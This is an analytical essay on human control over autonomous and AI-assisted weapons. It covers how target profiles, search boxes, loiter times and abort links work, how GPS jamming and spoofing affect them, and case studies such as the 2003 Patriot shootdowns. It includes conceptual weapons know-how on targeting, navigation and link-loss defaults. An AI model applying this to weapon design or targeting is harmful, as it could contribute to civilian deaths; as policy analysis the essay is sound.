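A person who approves an attack on a specific object may not really be choosing the target. If software finds a tank, identifies it and proposes an attack, an officer who agrees within a few seconds may be doing little more than letting the attack go ahead.

Armed forces want the proposals to come faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool in June. In April, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. Once software can propose a target in seconds, human approval is likely to become the slowest step. If a headquarters has one officer to review 600 proposals an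 hour, the officer can spend six seconds on each, or a minute on each of 60 and leave 540 unexamined.

There is little evidence on how people behave when their role is to approve a machine's recommendations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. These warnings come from informed people, but they don't measure how approval works. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites is better evidence. Operators who merely approved recommendations did worse when the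 computer was wrong, although the experiment tested an interface and not officers in a real war. Published figures on how long people take to approve real strikes are hard to find.

People can approve the wrong target without a computer being involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still made the choice, because he had several sources and could have refused. He told his commander at once that the decision was his.

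A person can be said to have chosen a target if they knew something about it that didn't come from the software's recommendation, and could have refused the attack. This is a better test than speed alone, because a soldier who sees a tank turning its gun towards him decides in a second, and nobody would say that a machine decided for him. By this test, an officer who watches live video for ten seconds and recognises a gun barrel has chosen the target. If he instead spends five minutes rereading a list of coordinates, with nothing to check them against, it is more accurate to say that the software selected the target and he had a veto.

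The directive doesn't apply such a test. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, so they can make informed decisions, but it sets no minimum decision time or amount of independent information. Software could help people pass the test. Ramos thinks a system that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. Such a system would have to show an officer where its sources disagree, as well as what it recommends.

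### How a target profile works

When a weapon selects its own targets, its target profile determines what it can attack. Designers pick something a sensor can measure, such as heat, shape, weight, sound or a radio signal, and set the values that count as a match. Once deployed, the weapon compares its sensor readings with those values and attacks if they match.

A radar-hunting weapon such as the Harpy finds its targets by their radio signals. Its receiver can measure a signal's frequency and pulse timing, which the software compares with a library of enemy radars. The target profile is narrow if few other transmitters share those values. It would be much wider if the library listed only a frequency band, because many merchant ships have navigation radars that work at around 9.4 gigahertz, and some military radars use nearby frequencies.

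Magnetic sea mines have a cruder profile. The simplest explode when a passing steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field strongly enough, so a tanker can trigger one as well as a warship can. Sound can distinguish targets more precisely. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, did not respond to surface ships and released a torpedo only after detecting a particular type of submarine noise. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects at that depth and allied submarines knew which areas to avoid.

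By contrast, an image classifier, which is software that sorts pictures into categories, gets its profile from labelled examples. Engineers collect many pictures, and people label them "tank", "lorry", "bus" and so on. A program guesses each picture's label, compares its guess with the human label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can score pictures that it has never processed before. On the battlefield, it scores each object in the camera's view, and the weapon treats the object as a tank if its "tank" score is above a threshold that people have set. A lower threshold finds more half-hidden tanks but also misidentifies more tractors as tanks.

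The profile consists of the learned numbers and the threshold, not a written description of a tank, so engineers have to test the classifier to find out what it matches. If all the tanks in the training pictures stood on open ground, good results there are weak evidence that the classifier will recognize a tank in a street or under snow. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a campaign paper on ten weapons, notes that older systems mostly had fixed target profiles, while newer technology makes more complex or changeable ones possible.

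A weapon compares sensor readings with its target library, so an object outside the library can still match if it produces a similar reading. Work's assurance that a weapon won't attack anything outside its library therefore needs a qualification. Target class breadth should include everything that would match in practice, even objects the designers never had in mind.

### The same profile in a desert and in a town

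The breadth of a target class also depends on what is nearby. A profile that matches any vehicle is narrow at a desert airstrip where the only vehicles belong to an enemy air force, but in a town it also matches buses, ambulances and delivery vans.

A more selective profile has the same problem. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian ones. At an airstrip with 20 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, it would on average produce 18 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so fewer than one match in a hundred would be civilian. In a town with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the same software would on average produce 18 correct matches and 40 false ones, so more than two thirds of the matches would be civilian. A longer search over a wider area gives it more chances to make such errors.

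The ICRC therefore considers an attack legally indiscriminate if a crew activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier where the crew could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The crew can't judge this from the target profile alone because it also needs to know what else is on the roads.

Ramos opposes letting autonomous weapons make the decision to kill in close ground combat, but accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Those places contain little that could confuse a sensor, whereas a street in a city at war has burned-out cars, rubble and people moving unpredictably. But the sky isn't always simple. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near a commercial air route, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes the shootdown to the mental overload of the ship's commanders, who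 were dealing with several threats at once, and thinks better software to combine the data might have prevented it. That may be so, but it is also much harder to define an accurate profile for hostile aircraft beside an airline route than over an empty ocean.

### Tanks, fuel stores and people

A profile can be accurate and still lead to an unlawful attack, because the law doesn't define targets by their appearance. Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

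A tank is a military objective by nature, since armies build tanks to fight. A civilian fuel store becomes one by use if the enemy fills its lorries there. When the enemy moves on, the store usually becomes a protected civilian object again, but it looks the same to a camera because no shape or heat pattern shows that a store supplies the enemy. The ICRC gives the examples of a hotel that houses troops and a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. An object can also be a military objective by purpose, which is even harder to detect because it depends on what the enemy intends to do, such as cross a certain bridge. Where there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that it is civilian.

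This is why the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It claims only that the risk is lower with these objects, which seems right because even a tank isn't always a valid target. A burned-out tank can still match the target profile, although attacking it brings no military advantage. If both armies use the same model of tank, the profile also matches friendly tanks.

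Profiles of people are the most disputed, because a person can gain or lose protection from attack within seconds and look much the same to a sensor. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is a lawful target while he does so, and he looks the same in both cases. Soldiers are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look nearly the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

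Even along a front line kept clear of civilians, a weapon whose target profile matches any person would still match soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms or on a large scale could amount to a denial of quarter, fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

A defender of these weapons could answer that artillery crews can't see a soldier raising his hands either, and the law allows artillery. But artillery crews often fire at a place that an observer has just reported on, and the shells land soon afterwards, while a drone may single out a person long after anyone last looked at the area. This is a good objection to a drone that searches for hours and a weaker one to a munition that flies for a few seconds towards a trench that somebody is watching, although in that case a person has already chosen the group. The ICRC argues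 that states should agree on its proposed ban before armies develop autonomous weapons for attacking people, because existing systems other than mines mostly attack objects.

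## Where may the weapon search, and for how long?

A weapon that selects its own targets can attack only what it comes across, which depends on where it goes and how long it stays. The geographic box restricts where it may search, and the loiter time restricts how long. A crew can set both before launch, even for a drone with no radio link, so these limits matter most when nobody is choosing the individual target.

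A homing missile hardly needs limits on where or how long it searches. If a crew fires one at an enemy ship 40 kilometres away, at 900 kilometres an hour it arrives in under three minutes. If its seeker switches on for the last 10 kilometres, it searches for 40 seconds, in which a ship making 30 knots covers about 600 metres. *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) quotes Scharre's comparison of such a missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The dog finds its own way to a suspect the police have already chosen. A drone that searches for six hours has no target chosen in advance. In that time the ship could travel more than 300 kilometres, and the drone could pass over many other ships.

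### Fuel, map, timer and seeker

Fuel or battery life sets the outer limit for any flying weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found loiter times ranging from 10 minutes for the American Switchblade to 9 hours for a later version of the Israeli Harpy. Most loitering munitions can't return to base, so they destroy themselves if they find no target. Fuel is a dependable limit because nobody can override it, but it is usually a loose one. It also limits time in the air rather than distance over the ground. A drone with six hours of fuel and an airspeed of 100 kilometres an hour can end up 600 kilometres from its launcher, or 840 kilometres away with a steady tailwind of 40 kilometres an hour.

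A map area is a tighter limit. The weapon's software stores the coordinates of a boundary and repeatedly checks whether the weapon's estimated position is inside it. If it isn't, the weapon may turn back, hold its attack or end its flight, depending on the design. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, crews give the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile and Norway's Naval Strike Missile a search area and a type of target instead of one specific target. The operator must first assess whether the area contains friendly troops, civilians or civilian objects. The operator also sets a minimum flight time, presumably so that the missile doesn't attack something near its own side on the way.

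A timer ends the search at a set moment, even if the weapon still has fuel. An enemy cannot jam the timer because it needs no outside signal. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes that any weapon its users cannot switch off in time should have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs out.

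The seeker's field of view limits where a weapon can search, even without a programmed boundary. A sensor that covers a strip 1 kilometre wide can't detect an object 2 kilometres to the side, however large the programmed area. In a drone that flies for hours, though, the field of view only determines how quickly the searched area grows.

People can also enforce the limits directly by fixing a weapon in place, steering its movement by remote control, or switching it on for only a limited time (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020). Their study, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, is the most detailed argument for limiting both time and area.

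### When an enemy jams satellite navigation

A map boundary can confine a weapon only as accurately as the weapon estimates its own position, usually from satellite systems such as GPS. An enemy can jam the signal by drowning it in noise, or spoof it by broadcasting false signals that the receiver accepts. Jamming is easier to handle, because the software can detect that it has lost the signal and switch to a backup. If an enemy spoofs the signal, the software may compute a position inside the permitted area while the weapon is flying over the next province.

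The usual backup is a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure changes in speed and direction. Software adds up these changes to estimate how far the drone has moved from its last reliable position. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts. *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, describes these sensors through an interview with the head of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company. Some drones correct the drift by comparing the camera's view of roads, rivers and land contours with stored satellite images, a method Ukrainian officials describe in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The idea is decades old and American in origin, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). It presumably works less well over open water or unbroken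 snow, where there is little to match.

One manufacturer, Perun, says in razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed* that its optical navigation has an error of up to 5 per cent without a satellite signal. If that is a share of the distance flown since the last reliable position, a common way to express drift, the drone could be 5 kilometres off after 100 kilometres. To keep it inside a square 20 kilometres on a side, its crew would then have to program a boundary 5 kilometres inside the real one on every side. That would leave a square 10 kilometres on a side, a quarter of the original area. To comply with the American directive's area limit, crews would need either a margin like this or a setting that prevents attacks once the possible error grows too large.

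A short time limit is a crude substitute for a search boundary on a map, because it restricts how far a drone can travel even if its navigation fails. In 10 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, a drone can get no more than about 17 kilometres from where it began its search, ignoring wind.

Planned routes sometimes fail. Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, Estonia's defence minister said in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six fell in Estonia, including one that hit a power plant chimney in March. Ukraine says it didn't plan routes through Estonia, and nothing found in the wreckage has contradicted this. Possible causes include human or technical errors in setting the routes. After NATO jets shot down a drone over eastern Latvia in August, Latvian authorities examined whether Russian electronic warfare had diverted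 it, according to Enikos' Greek news report *Συναγερμός στη Βαλτική* (2026). In November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

None of these reports describes a drone choosing its own targets, so the danger was mainly where the drones came down. A stray drone that attacked whatever matched its target profile would be searching for targets in a country at peace.

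### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, and its camera covers a strip 1 kilometre wide. It therefore searches 100 square kilometres of new ground an hour, or about 17 in 10 minutes and 600 in 6 hours. It strikes the first object that matches its target profile. The area has one real target for every 10 square kilometres, and the software recognises 90 per cent of them. It also has one look-alike, such as a farm lorry, per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of these for targets.

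Each square kilometre then produces, on average:

- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 correct matches;
- 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 false matches.

That makes 0.10 matches in total, of which 0.01 are false, so about 10 per cent of strikes are wrong.

If the crew sends the same drone to an area where real targets are ten times rarer, correct matches fall to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per square kilometre, while false matches stay at 0.01. The share of wrong strikes is then 0.01 ÷ 0.019, or about 53 per cent, although the software is as accurate as before.

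Neither calculation includes flight time, which affects the chance that the drone strikes anything at all. In the sparse area, the drone meets 0.019 matches per square kilometre, counting both correct and false ones. In 10 minutes it would search 16.7 square kilometres and meet 16.7 × 0.019 = 0.32 matches on average. If objects are scattered at random, the chance of meeting none is *e* to the power of minus 0.32, or 73 per cent, so the chance of a strike is 27 per cent. Since 53 per cent of strikes there are wrong, the chance that the flight ends in a wrong strike is 0.27 × 0.53, or about 14 per cent.

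Over 6 hours the drone meets an average of 600 × 0.019 = 11.4 matches, and the chance that it meets none is about 1 in 90,000. It is almost certain to strike something, so the chance of a wrong strike rises to about 53 per cent. The same method gives the figures for the area with more targets.

| Area | Search time | No strike | Correct strike | Wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 real targets per km² | 10 minutes | 19% | 73% | 8% |
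| 0.1 real targets per km² | 6 hours | Almost 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 real targets per km² | 10 minutes | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| 0.01 real targets per km² | 6 hours | Almost 0% | 47% | 53% |

The search box determines what share of strikes hit the wrong target, because it determines the mix of real targets and look-alikes the drone meets. A longer search makes a strike more likely. The short flight over the sparse area looks fairly safe only because the drone usually finds nothing to attack.

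Enlarging the search box makes strikes less accurate if real targets are sparser in the added area. Suppose the crew starts with 100 square kilometres of the target-rich area and adds 500 square kilometres of the sparse one. The larger box averages 0.025 real targets per square kilometre. If the drone searched it evenly, about 31 per cent of its strikes would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent in the original box.

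The drone in the example can make only one mistake, since it destroys itself in the attack. If it carried enough bombs to attack every match, it would make an average of 6 wrong strikes and 5.4 correct ones in six hours over the sparse area. This supports another limit in the ICRC's submission, on the number of attacks an autonomous weapon can carry out.

The division between box and time also holds only if the drone keeps moving to new ground, and loitering munitions often circle. Suppose the drone passes 36 times over the same 17 square kilometres of the sparse area in its six hours. About 85 per cent of boxes that size would contain no real target, but the camera would pass over a look-alike about 600 times. If each pass carried an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a drone with no real target in its box would almost certainly strike a look-alike, so about 85 per cent of flights would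 end in a wrong strike. If the software instead classified each object the same way every time, the extra passes would add no risk and the figure would stay near 14 per cent. Real software probably falls somewhere in between, since the light and the camera angle change from one pass to the next. A small box is therefore not a reason to leave out the time limit.

### Why knowledge of an area goes stale

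The example also assumes that nothing on the ground changes during the flight. In practice, conditions do change, and what a commander knew at launch gradually becomes outdated. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues call this the "context challenge".

Their argument starts from the law of war, which judges a target by the circumstances at the time. A soldier who fires at a tank in plain view can answer for that moment, but a commander who launches a searching drone has to answer at launch for an attack that may happen hours later, in a place the commander can't name. The commander's judgment holds only if the planning assumptions are still true when the drone strikes. Their examples of changed circumstances are a house that enemy forces have left and civilians who have moved close to a target.

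Suppose a commander studies a valley at nine in the morning and finds no civilian traffic, with all friendly troops on the near side of a river. By three in the afternoon, families may be driving through the valley to escape fighting elsewhere, and the troops may have crossed the river. A drone launched at nine would still be searching based on the commander's morning assessment.

Longer searches give conditions more time to change. Larger areas contain more places where they can change, and are harder to keep under observation. Searching 10 square kilometres for one hour leaves 10 square-kilometre-hours in which something can go wrong with the plan, while searching 600 square kilometres for six hours leaves 3,600. This is why the ICRC and SIPRI authors want limits on both. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) had already distinguished reliability, or how often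 a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A drone can work perfectly for six hours even if its crew cannot predict what it will meet during that time.

How quickly a user's knowledge goes out of date depends on where the weapon operates. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users can sometimes rely on their assumptions for a weapon's whole operation, for instance if its only targets are warships or incoming missiles. Among civilians, circumstances can change too quickly for users to rely on planning assumptions alone. Boulanin and colleagues therefore give no maximum in hours or kilometres, but argue that a weapon that operates for a long time needs tighter limits of other kinds, such as a narrower target profile, a smaller area, or an exclusion zone that keeps out civilian ships and aircraft.

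The argument also depends on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when somebody activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that matches the profile is in danger. On another reading, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The first view seems more useful, since a person is making a decision at activation and may not be making one at detection. But under the first view, a six-hour search is a six-hour attack, which the commander must be able to judge in advance.

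A drone's camera provides newer information than a commander's morning briefing, and the authors report that some experts at their 2019 workshop thought better technology could eventually overcome such problems. Those experts have a point about simple facts, such as whether a tank is still at a crossroads. But a camera is much less useful for finding out whether people are sheltering in the house next to the tank, and the law also requires a judgment about whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to them. Live video could keep the commander's knowledge current, but only while the radio link works.

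The study relies on legal reasoning, experience with existing weapons and fictional scenarios, not on counts of strikes that went wrong. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions and examined their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They concluded that the growing range and flight time of some types appear to make it less predictable where, when and against whom force is used, and they recommend controls on duration and area. They used public sources, which they say reveal little about how much control operators exercise. There are strong reasons to expect longer and wider searches to be riskier, but nobody seems to have measured how much riskier they are in real wars.

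### The military case for longer searches

Armed forces want longer searches because many valuable targets move or hide. A mobile missile launcher can drive away before a missile aimed at its last known position arrives, and a radar crew can switch off its transmitter until the danger passes. Boulanin and Verbruggen list persistence and reach among the advantages military planners expect from autonomy. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says extra flight time lets a loitering munition look for known and unknown missile sites without putting a pilot at risk, and jets can then follow through the cleared area. In the sparse area of the worked example, a longer flight raises the chance of destroying a real target from 13 to 47 per cent, so a commander who counted only destroyed targets would always choose the six-hour flight.

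There is also a military objection, which Scharre discussed in a 2014 article for Just Security, a website on law and security. The US Navy had trouble using its anti-ship Tomahawk because it had no good way of finding distant Soviet ships. Officers who didn't know roughly where the ships were wouldn't know where to fire, and if they had known, a homing missile would have been enough. Scharre thought that searching a wider area, loitering longer, or searching a likely spot such as a border or choke point could overcome many of these problems.

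Of these options, the choke point is the easiest to keep mission-bounded, because the search box can be small and the crew can pick a place that enemy vehicles use and civilians avoid. A mountain pass that refugees also use would be a terrible choice, however small the box. In the sparse area, the share of wrong strikes would fall from 53 per cent back to 10 per cent if look-alikes were also ten times rarer there.

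A crew can also separate flight time from search time. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching. A drone could wait for hours with its warhead disarmed, then search for ten minutes after somebody reports a launcher nearby. The commander would get much of the benefit of a long flight and could use fresh information to decide when to search.

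It also requires a radio message. Jamming can block that message and the live video that would update the commander's knowledge. Commanders therefore have the strongest reason to want a long unsupervised search where they are least able to find out that their information is out of date.

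## Can people call it off or give it a new task?

If a commander learns while the drone is in flight that families are now driving through the valley, the news helps only if there is still a way to stop the attack. An operator may be able to send the drone a stop command, or a rule people set before launch may end the attack without one. Some weapons, like the anti-ship missile in the opening example, have neither.

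An operator who can send commands to a weapon in flight can respond to anything they learn, including things nobody foresaw. Operators of Israel's Harop loitering munition can supervise it remotely and abort a mission, according to Defense Mirror's *Precision in the Skies*, whereas the Harpy attacks on its own. But the command has to arrive in time. If a drone dives at 50 metres a second and its operator needs five seconds to receive the video, recognise a bus and press the abort button, the drone covers 250 metres before the command is sent. If the dive began 200 metres from the bus, the command would come too late.

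A preset rule works even when nobody is watching. It can be a timer, a map boundary, or an instruction to give up if the weapon finds no target. But it covers only the conditions people wrote down. If they set a timer for two hours and a ceasefire begins after one, the drone keeps searching for another hour.

### When the radio link fails

An enemy can jam the link that carries an abort command. Warrior Maven's *Tank destroying Switchblade drone now more lethal multi domain* quotes an executive at AV, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, who describes the war in Ukraine as heavily focused on electronic warfare. In response, AV is hardening the drone's signals and modifying its data link. Hardening makes jamming more difficult but not impossible, so designers also have to decide what a weapon does if it loses contact.

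| Default on losing the link | Can the weapon still attack? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No | Needs spare fuel and a way to land, which most loitering munitions lack |
| Circle until the link comes back | Not while it waits | Burns fuel, exposes the weapon to fire, and needs a second default for when fuel runs low |
| Destroy itself | No | The crew loses the weapon, and the wreckage falls on somebody's land |
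| Carry on | Yes | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |

If enemy jamming cuts the link to a drone, an instruction to "carry on" can mean two very different things. If an operator had already picked out a tank, a drone that finishes the attack is still carrying out a person's choice, although the operator can no longer withdraw it. If the operator had not picked a target, the drone has to search and select one without supervision.

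Under heavy jamming, what a weapon does when it loses its link matters more than whether it has an abort button. Suppose two drones are searching the same valley. One has an abort button and keeps searching if it loses the link. The other has no radio and stops searching after ten minutes. Without jamming, the drone with the button is easier to control. If jamming blocks the link for nine tenths of the flight, its operator can stop it only in the remaining tenth and can't choose when that will be, while the other drone still stops after ten minutes. When a manufacturer calls a weapon "supervised", the term describes how it operates without jamming.

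The default also affects what the enemy gains by jamming. If drones go home when they lose contact, a jammer protects everything around it. Armies that face a lot of jamming therefore have a strong reason to choose "carry on", or to build drones that need no radio link. If a rule requires a weapon to stop or ask its operator, a weapon without a link can only stop.

### Redirecting a weapon in flight

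Changing a weapon's target after launch can give people more control or less, depending on who changes it.

The version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that entered the American fleet in 2004 has a two-way satellite link. Controllers can send it to any of 15 preprogrammed alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command. The missile can also loiter while it waits for orders. *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities* (Tomkins, 2015) describes a test in which a destroyer launched a Tomahawk with a camera on board. The missile sent an image to fleet headquarters and circled, and controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on a Navy range off California.

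A person who can redirect the missile has more control than one who can only watch, because they can use better information to change the attack as well as cancel it. The new target may still be a worse choice, since planners had time to study the 15 alternates, while a controller who types in new coordinates may have a few minutes. The missile will fly to those coordinates even if they are wrong.

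Experimental American glide bombs have changed targets with no person involved. Under a programme called Golden Horde, the US Air Force linked modified Small Diameter Bombs by radio so they could share information. In a February 2021 test, an aircraft released four of them. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*, the bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, applied rules loaded before the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and hit them at coordinated times.

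Those rules are constraints written by a mission planner. The bombs may also use only approved "plays", which are set behaviours they can switch on under certain conditions. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs detected a GPS jammer, but their rules ranked other targets higher, so they chose the two highest-ranked targets. A faulty software load then kept the new locations from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs struck a fail-safe location, as the laboratory reported in *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*. A glide bomb has no engine and can't return or circle, so its planners have to choose where it will fall if the plan fails.

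The laboratory calls these weapons semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and an approved list of plays. But autonomous weapons follow preset rules too, and the American directive's definition depends on whether an operator selected the targets. The bombs are semi-autonomous if the planner loads six particular targets for them to divide up, but autonomous if the planner loads kinds of target and the bombs search for examples, however strict their rules are. A target that appears in mid-flight sounds more like the second case, although on a test range the staff presumably knew where everything was.

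Even a list of particular targets can leave the software to decide how many weapons go to each. Suppose a planner approves four bombs for four targets, one of them a bridge near some houses, after judging the risk to the houses from a single bomb. If the other three targets are gone and all four bombs switch to the bridge, the people in the houses face a danger that nobody assessed. A limit on how many weapons may switch to each target would prevent that.

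People could also give the same bombs new orders in flight. In the final test, in May 2021, a ground station sent them a new high-priority target, according to *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The Air Force had said after the first test that it didn't intend to field the technology on this particular bomb.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

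Supervision is supposed to let a person catch the machine's mistakes. The fullest public record of such supervision in war concerns Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the US Army's efforts to improve its crews' vigilance after 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight, so even the automatic mode gives a person two chances to prevent a mistake.

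On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply, and launched.

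The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight kinds of contributory factor, including the target profile. Engineers had based its criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, which made them broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to its base. The jet's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning here that it was cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

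After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the standby setting was all that had kept the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

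The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command's inquiry. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The accounts may be compatible on the order, since Hawley says that bringing the launchers to ready was tantamount to ordering an attack. Hawley's version matters because a person triggered a launch without meaning to, while Central Command's matters because several people agreed on a mistake. Their agreement was weak evidence because they were all relying on similar equipment.

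### Blame and causes

The official inquiries mostly cleared the crews. Central Command found that the crew that hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense," within the rules and without negligence, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also decided against disciplining anyone over the F/A-18. An Army board, however, recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the launch and hadn't done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he seems right. The abort function existed, but the officer had no particular reason to doubt a system that the Army had told him to trust.

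The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", that crews had learned to trust the software, and that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already gone further, advising units to run Patriot manually.

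Hawley doubts that more supervision will help much by itself. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army gave its crews less training and used less experienced people. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Work writes that Patriot can "revert quickly to human control", but even if the system switches modes quickly, the crew may not be ready to take over.

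*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the malfunction more to how the Army bought the software. It argues that the Army's users and its contractors were too disconnected during development, and that a better organisational culture among the crews would not have prevented the malfunction. The British finding that the criteria were too broad supports this, because greater alertness in the last minute would not have narrowed them.

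This kind of accident can also happen when a person decides to fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American jets in the Red Sea, on its captain's decision. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's IFF was faulty and the people on watch didn't know. Calling off a mistaken attack depends on someone recognizing the mistake, and the jets' crews did so long before anyone with the authority to stop the attack acted.

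### When missiles arrive faster than people can react

There is still a good case for automatic modes. Suppose the radar identifies 20 ballistic missiles 100 kilometres away, approaching together at 1.5 kilometres a second. They land in about 67 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check and approve each interception can deal with six of them, even ignoring the interceptors' flight time, and the other 14 get through. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such an attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who distrust the system too much can also cause it to fail.

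In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

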